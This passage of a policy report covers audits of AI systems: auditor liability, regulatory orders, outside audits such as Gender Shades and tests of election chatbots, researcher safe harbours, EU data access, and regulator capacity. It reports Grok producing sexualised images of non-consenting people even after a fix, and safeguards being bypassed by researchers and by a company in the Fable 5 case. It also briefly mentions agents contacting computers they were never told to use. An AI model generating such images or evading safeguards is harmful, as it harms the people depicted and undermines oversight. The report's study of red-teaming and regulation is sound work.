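Auditors have less protection when someone is physically hurt. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the shoes carried the magazine's seal. In 2021 a French appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland, which had certified PIP's breast implants, had been negligent. An AI certifier could face similar claims from customers who relied on its mark. A rejected job applicant would find it harder to sue, because they probably never saw the certificate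 and so did not rely on it.

SB 813 leaves these rules as they are, while the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from claims over mere carelessness. The threat of a lawsuit can make auditors more careful, but a single $60 million judgment would equal the fees from 100 audits at $600,000 each. Auditors might also hedge their reports so heavily that no one could act on them.

### Audits that an order requires

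In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards. The FTC alleged that between 2012 and 2020 the system wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters, and that errors were more common in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In one five-day period the system produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle, all for the same stored image. According to the complaint, Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it. The company disputed the allegations but settled.

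The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and made it delete the images and any models built from them. If it used another automated biometric system, or returned to facial recognition after the ban, it would have to test the system before use and at least once a year afterwards, and stop using it if it couldn't control the risks to customers. Most audits in this field have no such consequence. But Rite Aid could do the tests itself, because the order required independent assessors only for its data security. The chain closed its last stores in 2025, so nobody will learn how well the arrangement would have worked.

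A settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta went further by adding numerical targets and an outside reviewer. The department had alleged that Meta's advertising system discriminated in choosing who saw housing advertisements. Under the settlement, by the end of 2023, the mix of people who saw an advertisement was to differ by no more than 10% from the eligible audience. Meta had to achieve this for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. The consultancy Guidehouse checked the results. Negotiators could set such precise targets because they were dealing with one company and one system whose data they had seen, which would be much harder for a legislature writing a rule for every company.

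### Does protection produce better audits?

Shielding audit findings from use in court can encourage companies to commission audits, but it may also reward superficial ones. Without any shield, a company can be worse off for having commissioned an audit. Suppose a software firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its hiring tool is unlawfully biased. If it is, the damages would be $4 million, half for past harm and half for future harm. Victims have a 10% chance of winning without an audit report and a 40% chance with one. A thorough audit costs $20,000 and always finds the bias, and a $50,000 fix then prevents the future harm.

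| The firm's choice | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|
| No audit | $80,000 |
| Thorough audit, and victims can use the report | $190,000 |
| Thorough audit, with the report protected if the firm fixes the bias | $70,000 |
| Thorough audit, and certification gives immunity | $30,000 |
| Superficial $5,000 audit that finds nothing, and certification gives immunity | $5,000 |

A firm saves money by not looking for bias if its audit findings can be used against it in court. If the law instead gives the findings full immunity, the firm buys the cheapest certificate and the bias continues. Protecting the report only when the firm fixes the problem makes a thorough audit slightly cheaper than not looking.

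Since the 1990s, US lending law has let lenders that test themselves for discrimination keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs if they correct any likely violation. A lender might, for example, send in pairs of pretend applicants. It loses the protection if it uses the results in its own defence. The privilege doesn't cover ordinary loan files, so a rejected borrower can still look for evidence there. Workday's privilege, by contrast, lets a company keep its lawyers' tests secret whether or not it fixes what they reveal.

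Protection tied to repairs disadvantages people who have already suffered harm. In the example, their chance of winning falls from 40% to 10%. Companies may also use the protection mainly for small problems. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and promptly correct their own violations. The economists Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico studied the scheme in 2004 and found that the reported violations were typically minor.

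Courts can also make it more expensive for a firm not to test. If the absence of testing raised the victims' chance of winning from 10% to 25%, the firm's expected cost without an audit would be $200,000. It would then choose the thorough audit even though victims could use the report. California's employment regulations are a step toward this approach, and they don't deprive anyone of evidence. They work only if courts also examine the quality of the testing. Otherwise, a firm could satisfy the regulations with the $5,000 audit.

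## Audits by researchers, journalists and civil society groups

Researchers, journalists and campaign groups can test a company's product without asking, so the company can't limit what they examine as it can with an auditor it invites in. They can publish whatever they find, and they don't depend on the company for their next contract. But they can examine only what they can reach from outside, and they can't force anyone to act on their findings.

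### Ways to audit without consent

Researchers can create matched pairs of users, a method borrowed from studies of housing and job discrimination. Suppose a researcher sends the hiring tool 200 pairs of applications that differ only in having a man's or a woman's name. Only the man's application passes in 30 pairs, only the woman's passes in 12, and the other 158 pairs get equal treatment. If names made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. The researcher can conclude that the name affects the result, but cannot tell how many real applicants lose out. The test would also miss a tool that marks people down for career breaks, which women take more often.

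Results from matched accounts are harder to interpret for chatbots, which may answer differently when the same person asks twice. An auditor therefore has to measure how much answers vary within one account before attributing a difference between accounts to the user. States United's *AI and Elections* compared answers to voters' questions under different account conditions in 2026. Researchers at MIT are studying the same problem but thought it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

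Scripted queries are a simpler audit method. The auditor writes a list of questions, establishes the right answers, puts the questions to the system and grades the replies, as in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study by the think tank ISD of chatbots' answers about US elections. This method can prove that a chatbot gave wrong answers on certain dates, but it can't show how often real users ask those questions or whether they believe the replies.

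Researchers can learn what real users see by asking them to donate their data. In 2021 the Mozilla Foundation published a study in which YouTube users installed a browser extension and reported videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended 71% of those videos. That figure proves little by itself, since YouTube had said that recommendations accounted for about 70% of all viewing time. Mozilla also found that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for, which is more informative. But people who volunteer to report bad videos may not be typical viewers.

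Public-records requests apply only to public bodies, but they can reveal far more than querying a system can. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model that Rotterdam had used to score welfare recipients for fraud risk, so they could change one characteristic at a time and see how the score changed. But agencies often refuse to release suppliers' trade secrets.

Leaked documents can show what a company knew or allowed. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that permitted the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages. Such a leak is strong evidence of a company's policy, but it shows little about how the chatbots behave, because they may not follow the rulebook. The person leaking it may also have left out documents that put the company in a better light.

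Researchers can also check what companies choose to publish. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index with 1,350 fields on 30 AI agents. A gap in such an index means that outsiders can't check a safety claim, though the company may still have done the tests.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each person's skin tone and had software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii classify each face as male or female. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft's overall error rate of about 6% did not show this gap.

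The researchers sent the companies their results before publication. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the versions available in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
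| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

Microsoft's software made mistakes on about 56 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the photographs in the first audit, and on four in the retest. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos still had error rates close to those of the original three in the first audit, which suggests that publicity made the difference. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, and the companies could have tuned their software to a set of photographs they knew about. The retest was still useful, because IBM had reported an error rate of only 3.5% for its new version using photographs it had chosen itself.

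A more accurate product isn't necessarily safer to deploy, since police can also use accurate face recognition to track protesters. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its system, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to US police without a national law. The two audits had given critics their best-known evidence, but at first they led the companies only to fix their software. The companies withdrew or restricted it during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, more than two years after the first audit.

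### A welfare system that a court stopped

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from several agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Privacy groups, a trade union and two writers sued the state. They couldn't test the system's accuracy because the state wouldn't reveal the risk model, arguing that people would learn to evade it.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges found that nobody could verify whether the system discriminated, and that the law had too few safeguards to make up for this, particularly as the state had used SyRI only in what it considered problem neighbourhoods. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

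The campaigners therefore won without presenting an error rate. In effect, the court held the state's secrecy against it, whereas a lack of access usually disadvantages the outsider. The victory was limited, however, because Parliament later passed a wider data-sharing law that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### Grok's images in 2026

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined about 20,000 images from one week. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

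On 9 January X limited Grok's image replies to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot over the next two days, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. By mid-January X had announced that no user, paying or not, could use Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. The researchers' figures helped show that scattered complaints formed a pattern, but victims, journalists and ministers were also pressing X at the time, so nobody can say how much the audit contributed.

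Reuters reporters then tested the fix by giving Grok clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues, often with a warning that the person hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts. It had largely stopped posting such images publicly, but the chatbot still produced similar ones in private.

### A dispute over voting answers

In 2026 testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting, and 14% of the answers they got in October were wrong or outdated. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The group replied that it had gotten similar results on the web interface.

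Auditors like developer interfaces because a short program can send hundreds of questions and save every answer. But a consumer app often adds instructions and tools that the interface lacks. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes building voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works into ChatGPT. A test run through the developer interface could easily miss that information.

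In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and others tested five AI models through developer interfaces. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that most testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate, including a claim that Californians could vote by text message. Meta objected to the use of its developer interface (Fortune, 2024), and some of the organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that chatbots' websites sometimes give different answers.

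Repeating the questions was the right way to reply to Anthropic, but the strength of the reply depends on how many the group repeated. If it had put 100 questions to each interface, and one gave 14 wrong answers while the other gave eight, the difference could be due to chance. "Comparable" results from such a small check could hide a real improvement. Anthropic's own figures don't settle the matter either, because they measure whether a model looked for current information, not whether its answer was right. The company ran more than 600 prompts about the midterms and found that two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time.

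Both sides could resolve most of this disagreement by publishing their questions, the answers, the test dates and the interface they used. Results from the developer interface would matter even if the app did better, because other companies build products on that interface and voters may use those products.

### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

An uninvited auditor often has to break the company's rules. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of five AI companies and found that they often prohibited breaching guardrails, but testing a safeguard usually means trying to breach it. The company can then close the auditor's account, which ends the audit and makes it hard to repeat.

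*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. It also reports, from informal discussions among people who do this work, that some researchers delay a study until someone else has tried something similar. Others choose harmless attacks over dangerous ones, or share a serious flaw only with friends. Fear of a ban can therefore make published audits look more reassuring than they should.

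US computer-misuse law threatens outside auditors less than it used to. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that researchers who planned to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination wouldn't commit a crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. The Supreme Court narrowed the main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in 2021. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under that act. But HackerOne's chief legal officer said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A study of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, for instance, isn't obviously security research.

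The policy also doesn't stop private lawsuits. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the group published research critical of the platform. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, but a small organisation might not be able to afford the legal costs of such a case even if it won.

Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules on disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, they would not suspend those researchers' accounts. Because a criminal could pretend to be a researcher, universities or nonprofits could decide who qualifies, or companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. According to Stanford HAI, none of the seven leading developers that the paper examined offered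 comprehensive protection.

Companies have only partly adopted safe harbours for AI research. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding software flaws, launched one that its customers can adopt. Adopters promise to refrain from legal action over good-faith AI research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties sue them. The promise covers only systems the adopter owns or controls, so a bank could authorise tests of its own chatbot but not of the OpenAI or Google model underneath.

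CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control. OpenAI selects its outside testers and commissions their work, and some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows researchers to do only what is necessary to prove that a flaw exists, and asks them to coordinate the timing of publication. This is reasonable for a software bug, since early publication could help criminals, but less well suited to an audit. Measuring how often a safeguard fails takes hundreds of attacks, many more than it takes to prove that it can fail.

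### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Researchers used to get much of their data from platforms that shared it voluntarily. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online Harms*, Boutopoulou (2026) notes that X withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, the next year. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data, but only for studying systemic risks on the largest platforms and search engines.

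For public data, researchers apply directly to the platform. European Commission (2025) guidance requires them to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need. X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. X's December 2025 fine was partly for obstructing this access. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the decision bars platforms from using prices to restrict research, refusing people because of their affiliation or location, or banning scraping by contract. The rule on scraping removes one of the main legal risks for researchers who qualify.

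Researchers need a national regulator's approval to access non-public data, such as internal moderation rules or records of experiments on users. The regulator is usually Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the big platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland. The process opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns's notes from a conference on 16 September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (2026), record that regulators had still approved none.

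In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how they and a colleague applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven counts. Their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages, so they hadn't proved that they were university researchers. They had also said too little about security, commercial independence, the data they needed and what they would publish.

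They accept much of the blame and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure, with help from their university's lawyers and security staff. The data is sensitive enough to justify strict checks, but universities with large legal departments will pass them much more easily. Journalists and most campaign groups can't apply for non-public data at all. Approved researchers may also be unable to share the data with anyone who wants to check their findings.

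The right now extends to at least one chatbot. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026. The extra duties begin four months after designation. Researchers could then request, for example, records of how often ChatGPT showed official voting information, which would help with disputes like the one over Claude. They couldn't use Article 40 to examine a hiring tool.

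### From a finding to a decision

Press coverage is usually the quickest way to get a company to act. Meta changed its chatbot rulebook after Reuters asked about it, with no regulator involved. But a company can wait for attention to fade, and companies that sell only to other businesses may not care much about headlines.

A complaint to a regulator can lead to a binding order if the finding falls under a law the regulator enforces. A group that finds a chatbot giving wrong polling dates would have to identify the legal duty the company broke. Companies may also challenge the complaints process. X argued that the Irish regulator had exceeded its powers in handling users' complaints, but lost in the High Court in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026).

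Lawsuits are slower but can lead to detailed changes in a product. In 2016 ProPublica bought a housing advertisement on Facebook and excluded Black users from its audience. Fair-housing groups sued, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to remove such targeting options for housing, jobs and credit. That year researchers bought advertisements with neutral targeting and found that Facebook's own software still showed them to different racial groups at different rates. The Justice Department made a similar allegation in a case that Meta settled in 2022, nearly six years after ProPublica's first test.

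Public bodies can respond to a critical audit as customers, without proving that anyone broke the law. In 2020, Amsterdam drafted standard contract terms that require suppliers of algorithms to provide the information needed to check those algorithms. A city with such terms could demand the supplier's records, or choose another supplier when the contract ended. This works best before the city has come to depend on the system.

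Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel must give facts and reasons, and its alert can prompt the Commission to use its investigative powers. Campaign groups can't issue an alert themselves, so they would have to persuade the panel to issue one.

### Money, targets and mistakes

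Outside auditors avoid the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the company they audit, but their funding can still influence them. Many rely on grants from foundations, which may favour certain causes, and some academics accept money or free access from AI companies. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees makes it easier to get into the company's access programmes. Disclosing funding helps readers judge the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

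Auditors also tend to choose well-known systems that are easy to access. Anyone can test a popular chatbot, but testing a retail chain's hiring tool requires an employer's login. A regulator who investigated only what outsiders had reported would therefore focus too much on consumer products.

Selective publication also distorts the evidence. Suppose 20 groups independently test an unbiased system for bias, using a method that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. There is a 64% chance that at least one group finds "bias", and that group is the most likely to publish. Registering test plans in advance and publishing reassuring results would reduce this problem, though newspapers are rarely interested in such results.

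People can disagree about what an audit's results mean even when the numbers are right. In 2016, ProPublica studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. It found that among defendants who had not been charged with a new crime within two years, the software had labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

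Both claims can be true. Suppose a score catches 70% of future reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60% of the people it labels high risk in each group go on to reoffend. If half of the first group reoffends, the score wrongly labels 47% of those who don't reoffend as high risk. If 30% of the second group reoffends, that figure is only 20%. Calculating these figures correctly doesn't settle which kind of equality a court should require. COMPAS stayed in use, and in July 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores as long as they also received written warnings about its limits.

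## What a regulator must be able to do itself

Private auditors can test a system, and outside researchers can find faults that the auditors missed, but neither can order a company to take the system off the market. A regulator with that power also needs the skill to use it. New York City, for example, could fine employers over their hiring tools, but its staff missed most of the possible problems that state auditors found at the same companies.

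### Six tasks that stay with the state

Even if private auditors do all the routine testing, the state still has six tasks of its own:

| Task | Staff | Equipment | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the criteria | Scientists, statisticians, lawyers who draft rules | Results from several developers; intelligence on threats | To make binding rules and revise them |
| Read and challenge reports | People who have done audits or evaluations | A secure place to read full reports | To demand the evidence and question the auditor |
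| Re-test a sample | Engineers who can bring out a model's full abilities | Computers, private tests, saved copies of models | To get the system and its records without consent |
| Protect secrets | Security specialists, analysts with clearances | Classified computers, separate from the office network | To withhold secrets from publication and punish leaks |
| Act quickly on a warning | A technical team on call | A secure reporting line | To issue temporary orders |
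| Defend an order in court | Trial lawyers, expert witnesses | Saved logs and model versions | To compel evidence and enforce the order |

A regulator adds little if it only files audit reports. Its staff need to notice when an auditor tried only 20 times to get past a safeguard, or tested a version that never went on sale, and people who have never tested a model are unlikely to notice either problem.

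Khan points out that re-testing a model takes much less computing power than training it, because testers only have to run the model. Experts and classified computers cost more than that computing power. Security clearances are another obstacle, because agencies that hold secret information about weapons have no ready way to share it with AI testers in another department.

Nguyen and colleagues expect any organization with early access to every developer's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They suggest sorting findings into public ratings, results shared only with the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want these categories in place before the first sensitive finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

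Acting quickly can make a regulator's decision harder to defend in court. An official may have to suspend a model within a day and justify the decision to a judge months later. By then the developer may have replaced the model, so the regulator has to save its evidence when it acts.

### Checking a sample of audits

Suppose a regulator receives 2,000 audit reports on hiring tools in a year, and 5% of them are seriously wrong. If it re-tests 20 at random, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one bad report. It would have to re-test 59 to raise that chance to 95%. These figures assume that a re-test always exposes a bad report. If a re-test did so only 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one by re-testing 20 would fall to 56%.

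The regulator can find more bad reports by re-testing those with warning signs, such as complaints from applicants or an unusually low audit fee. Suppose 400 of the reports have a warning sign, and 80 of the 100 bad reports are among them. One in five of these 400 is bad, so re-testing 20 of them has a probability of 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%, of finding at least one bad report. On average it finds four, compared with one in the random sample.

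But if the regulator checked only reports with warning signs, it would never find the other 20 bad ones, and auditors would learn which signs to avoid. It also couldn't estimate how many reports are wrong overall. Re-testing 15 reports with warning signs and five chosen at random still gives a 97% chance of finding a bad one, and every auditor knows their work could be checked, as auditors did in the Gujarat experiment.

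There are too few audit reports on frontier models for a regulator to check only a sample of them. If eight developers each received two reports a year, there would be only 16, and a single bad one could matter a great deal. The regulator could instead repeat a few tests from every report, choosing them only after the auditor has submitted it.

### Capacity in 2026

CAISI, the US government's testing centre for frontier models, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts the centre's budget at $15 million and calls that too little to assess models systematically. The figure comes from IFP, another think tank, which added half of a two-year, $10 million loan to the $10 million Congress provided for fiscal year 2026.

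IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people for a year and nothing else. The 32 assessors in the earlier example of the FRONTIER Act's workload would cost $11 million a year, and the larger team of 320 would cost $112 million. Running 20 studies the size of Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI would take 40 person-years and cost $14 million.

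According to IFP, a basic version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and one that could do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. Sexton wants at least $100 million. Both think tanks favour a bigger centre, but the administration has also requested more money, $27 million for 2027. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

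More money wouldn't solve all of the centre's problems. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, one director lost the job in April within days of taking it, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its test results. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter with questions about reports that officials had ordered it to stop. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September.

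In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that political staff could alter or withhold awkward findings, while supporters expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps funding. Both could happen, and interference would be easier to detect if the centre resumed publishing its results.

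Britain spends far more. Its AI Security Institute has £66 million a year (about $89 million), more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing. DSIT, the government department that runs it, says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the institute tests models with their developers' agreement and has no power to keep a model off the market.

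The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. In 2025 the European Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but they work on the whole AI Act and on promoting European AI as well as on frontier models. That year the office invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help.

US states have given new duties to agencies with little experience with AI. California's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports under SB 53, and Illinois's emergency management agency will register developers and receive redacted audits. Both agencies mainly prepare for disasters such as floods, although the Illinois agency also inspects users of radioactive material. It is unclear how many people at either agency will work on AI. California's Government Operations Agency will have to assess would-be verifiers and keep the register of auditors, which it once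 expected to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, shows what a mature regulator can do. Carmakers certify their own cars, but NHTSA buys cars from ordinary dealers and has them tested, so manufacturers can't supply specially prepared ones. It publishes crash-test results and can order a recall. NHTSA had about 770 staff at the start of 2025 and about 550 after cuts that spring, which is still 13 times as many as CAISSI's whole budget would pay for. But a larger staff wouldn't make AI tests as reliable as crash tests. NHTSA can repeat a crash at the same speed with the same dummy, and decades of accident records show how its measurements relate to injuries.

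### Reviews that keep up with releases

Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. At that pace, it would release about 15 models between six-monthly reports and about 30 between yearly ones. A dangerous model released the day after a six-monthly report could be in use for half a year before the next report.

A regulator therefore also needs reviews that start when something happens:

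- A new model does much better than the last one on a test of dangerous abilities.
- The developer gives a model new tools, or opens a restricted feature to more users.
- The developer weakens a safeguard.
- A serious incident or near miss occurs, during testing or in use.
- An outsider gets past a safeguard that the last audit relied on.

Legislators would have to define these triggers precisely. Khan notes that a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. If the definition is too broad, the regulator gets thousands of trivial reports, and if it is too narrow, a developer can keep quiet about a near miss.

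Monitoring is easiest for systems that make many similar decisions. The imagined retail chain gets about 1,670 job applications a month. Suppose half come from men, and after an update the tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women. That gap is about 4.2 times the typical size of chance variation (the standard error), so the regulator would probably detect it from a single month's figures. But a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Raising the threshold to three standard errors would cut that to about 3% of years, and the test would still catch this gap in the first month 89% of the time.

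A regulator can't track the risk of a catastrophe with a monthly figure, so it has to look for early signs, such as agents contacting computers that nobody told them to use. The developer sees most of these signs first, so the regulator depends on the developer's incident reports. Khan points out that such reports can't cover models whose weights are public, because the developer doesn't see what users do with them.

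A regulator can reopen an old clearance more easily if the clearance lists what it relied on. Suppose the imagined hacking model passed its audit because a filter blocked requests for working attacks, and testers had failed to get past the filter in three weeks. In October a researcher gets past it. The regulator doesn't have to repeat the whole audit:

1. Its engineers confirm that the researcher's method works on the version in use.
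2. It suspends the hacking features and leaves the rest of the model available.
3. The developer repairs the filter, and an auditor tries the same method and variations on it.
4. The regulator restores the features, keeps the limit or withdraws the clearance, and publishes its reasons.

Nguyen and colleagues go further and suggest certifying a developer's system of continuous monitoring instead of a model at a particular moment. This would suit developers who release models quickly, but the regulator would then have to check that the monitoring works.

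### California's restriction on Waymo

California has used this kind of limited restriction on driverless cars. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The DMV cited repeated intrusions into construction zones despite earlier corrective action, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

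The DMV added a condition to Waymo's permit rather than revoking it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) adds that the restriction also covers the company's permit for driverless testing. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a trained person in the car. To return to freeways without one, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

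Waymo says that no collision or injury occurred in the construction zone. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. The DMV's decision is compatible with that figure, because an average over all roads is weak evidence about one kind of road. If 5% of the miles were on freeways and human drivers had injury crashes at the same rate on all roads, Waymo's cars could have 50% more injury crashes than human drivers on freeways and 89% fewer elsewhere, and the overall reduction would still be 82%.

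The restriction could still be a mistake. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, moving passengers into ordinary taxis will cause some injuries. A narrow restriction limits that harm because most of the service continues. The DMV has also used a harsher option. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo's rival Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

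The DMV could act within six days because Waymo already needed its permit. Approval can take much longer. The CPUC (2026), the state commission that oversees paid rides, approved one Waymo filing in August, 198 days after Waymo first submitted it, although Waymo had supplemented it in May. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, rules the DMV adopted in 2026 also let emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the cars must leave within two minutes.

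In June 2026, federal officials quickly issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's frontier model Fable 5, but with much less explanation. Sexton writes that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who hadn't taken part in earlier evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. Unlike Waymo, which knows what it has to fix, other AI developers could learn very little from the Fable 5 case about how to avoid a suspension.

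### Government testers or private auditors

Khan questions whether frontier models need private auditors. Governments use private assessors when there are too many products for officials to examine, but the United States has only about five frontier developers. Government testers wouldn't depend on a developer's fees, and they could use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. They might also be ready sooner than a new profession of licensed auditors.

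The number of developers understates the work, however. Five companies releasing models at Google's recent pace would produce about 150 a year. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline for testing it. If officials could test only 100 of the 150 in time, developers could release the other 50 without a government test. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. An extension would protect the public better but give the government less reason to hire enough testers.

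Sexton objects to government control mainly because of delay and political interference, and the Fable 5 directive makes the concern about interference hard to dismiss. Private auditors offer some protection against interference, but less than they seem to if a cabinet secretary still decides what happens to the model. It would make sense for government to test for the few dangers that can't be tested without secret knowledge and to repeat some of the auditors' work, while private auditors examine how companies are run. There are too many everyday systems, such as hiring tools, for government to test them all.

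Government testing would not end dependence on industry. The British institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISSI also relies on companies for some of its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes Scale AI's test of chemistry risks. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. That stake doesn't make the test biased, but government scientists should check the questions before relying on the test.

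One writer of Singer and colleagues' report on California's approach has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. Khan considers such moves close to unavoidable, because hardly anyone outside the leading developers has the necessary experience. Faster hiring wouldn't close the pay gap. IFP assumes a salary of about $195,000 in its estimate and wants the government to pay senior researchers more.

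A regulator can reduce the conflict of interest by barring its staff from working on a former employer's models and by requiring them to wait before taking a job at a company whose models they have tested. The first rule limits staffing only slightly, since a tester who came from one of the five developers could still examine the models of the other four.
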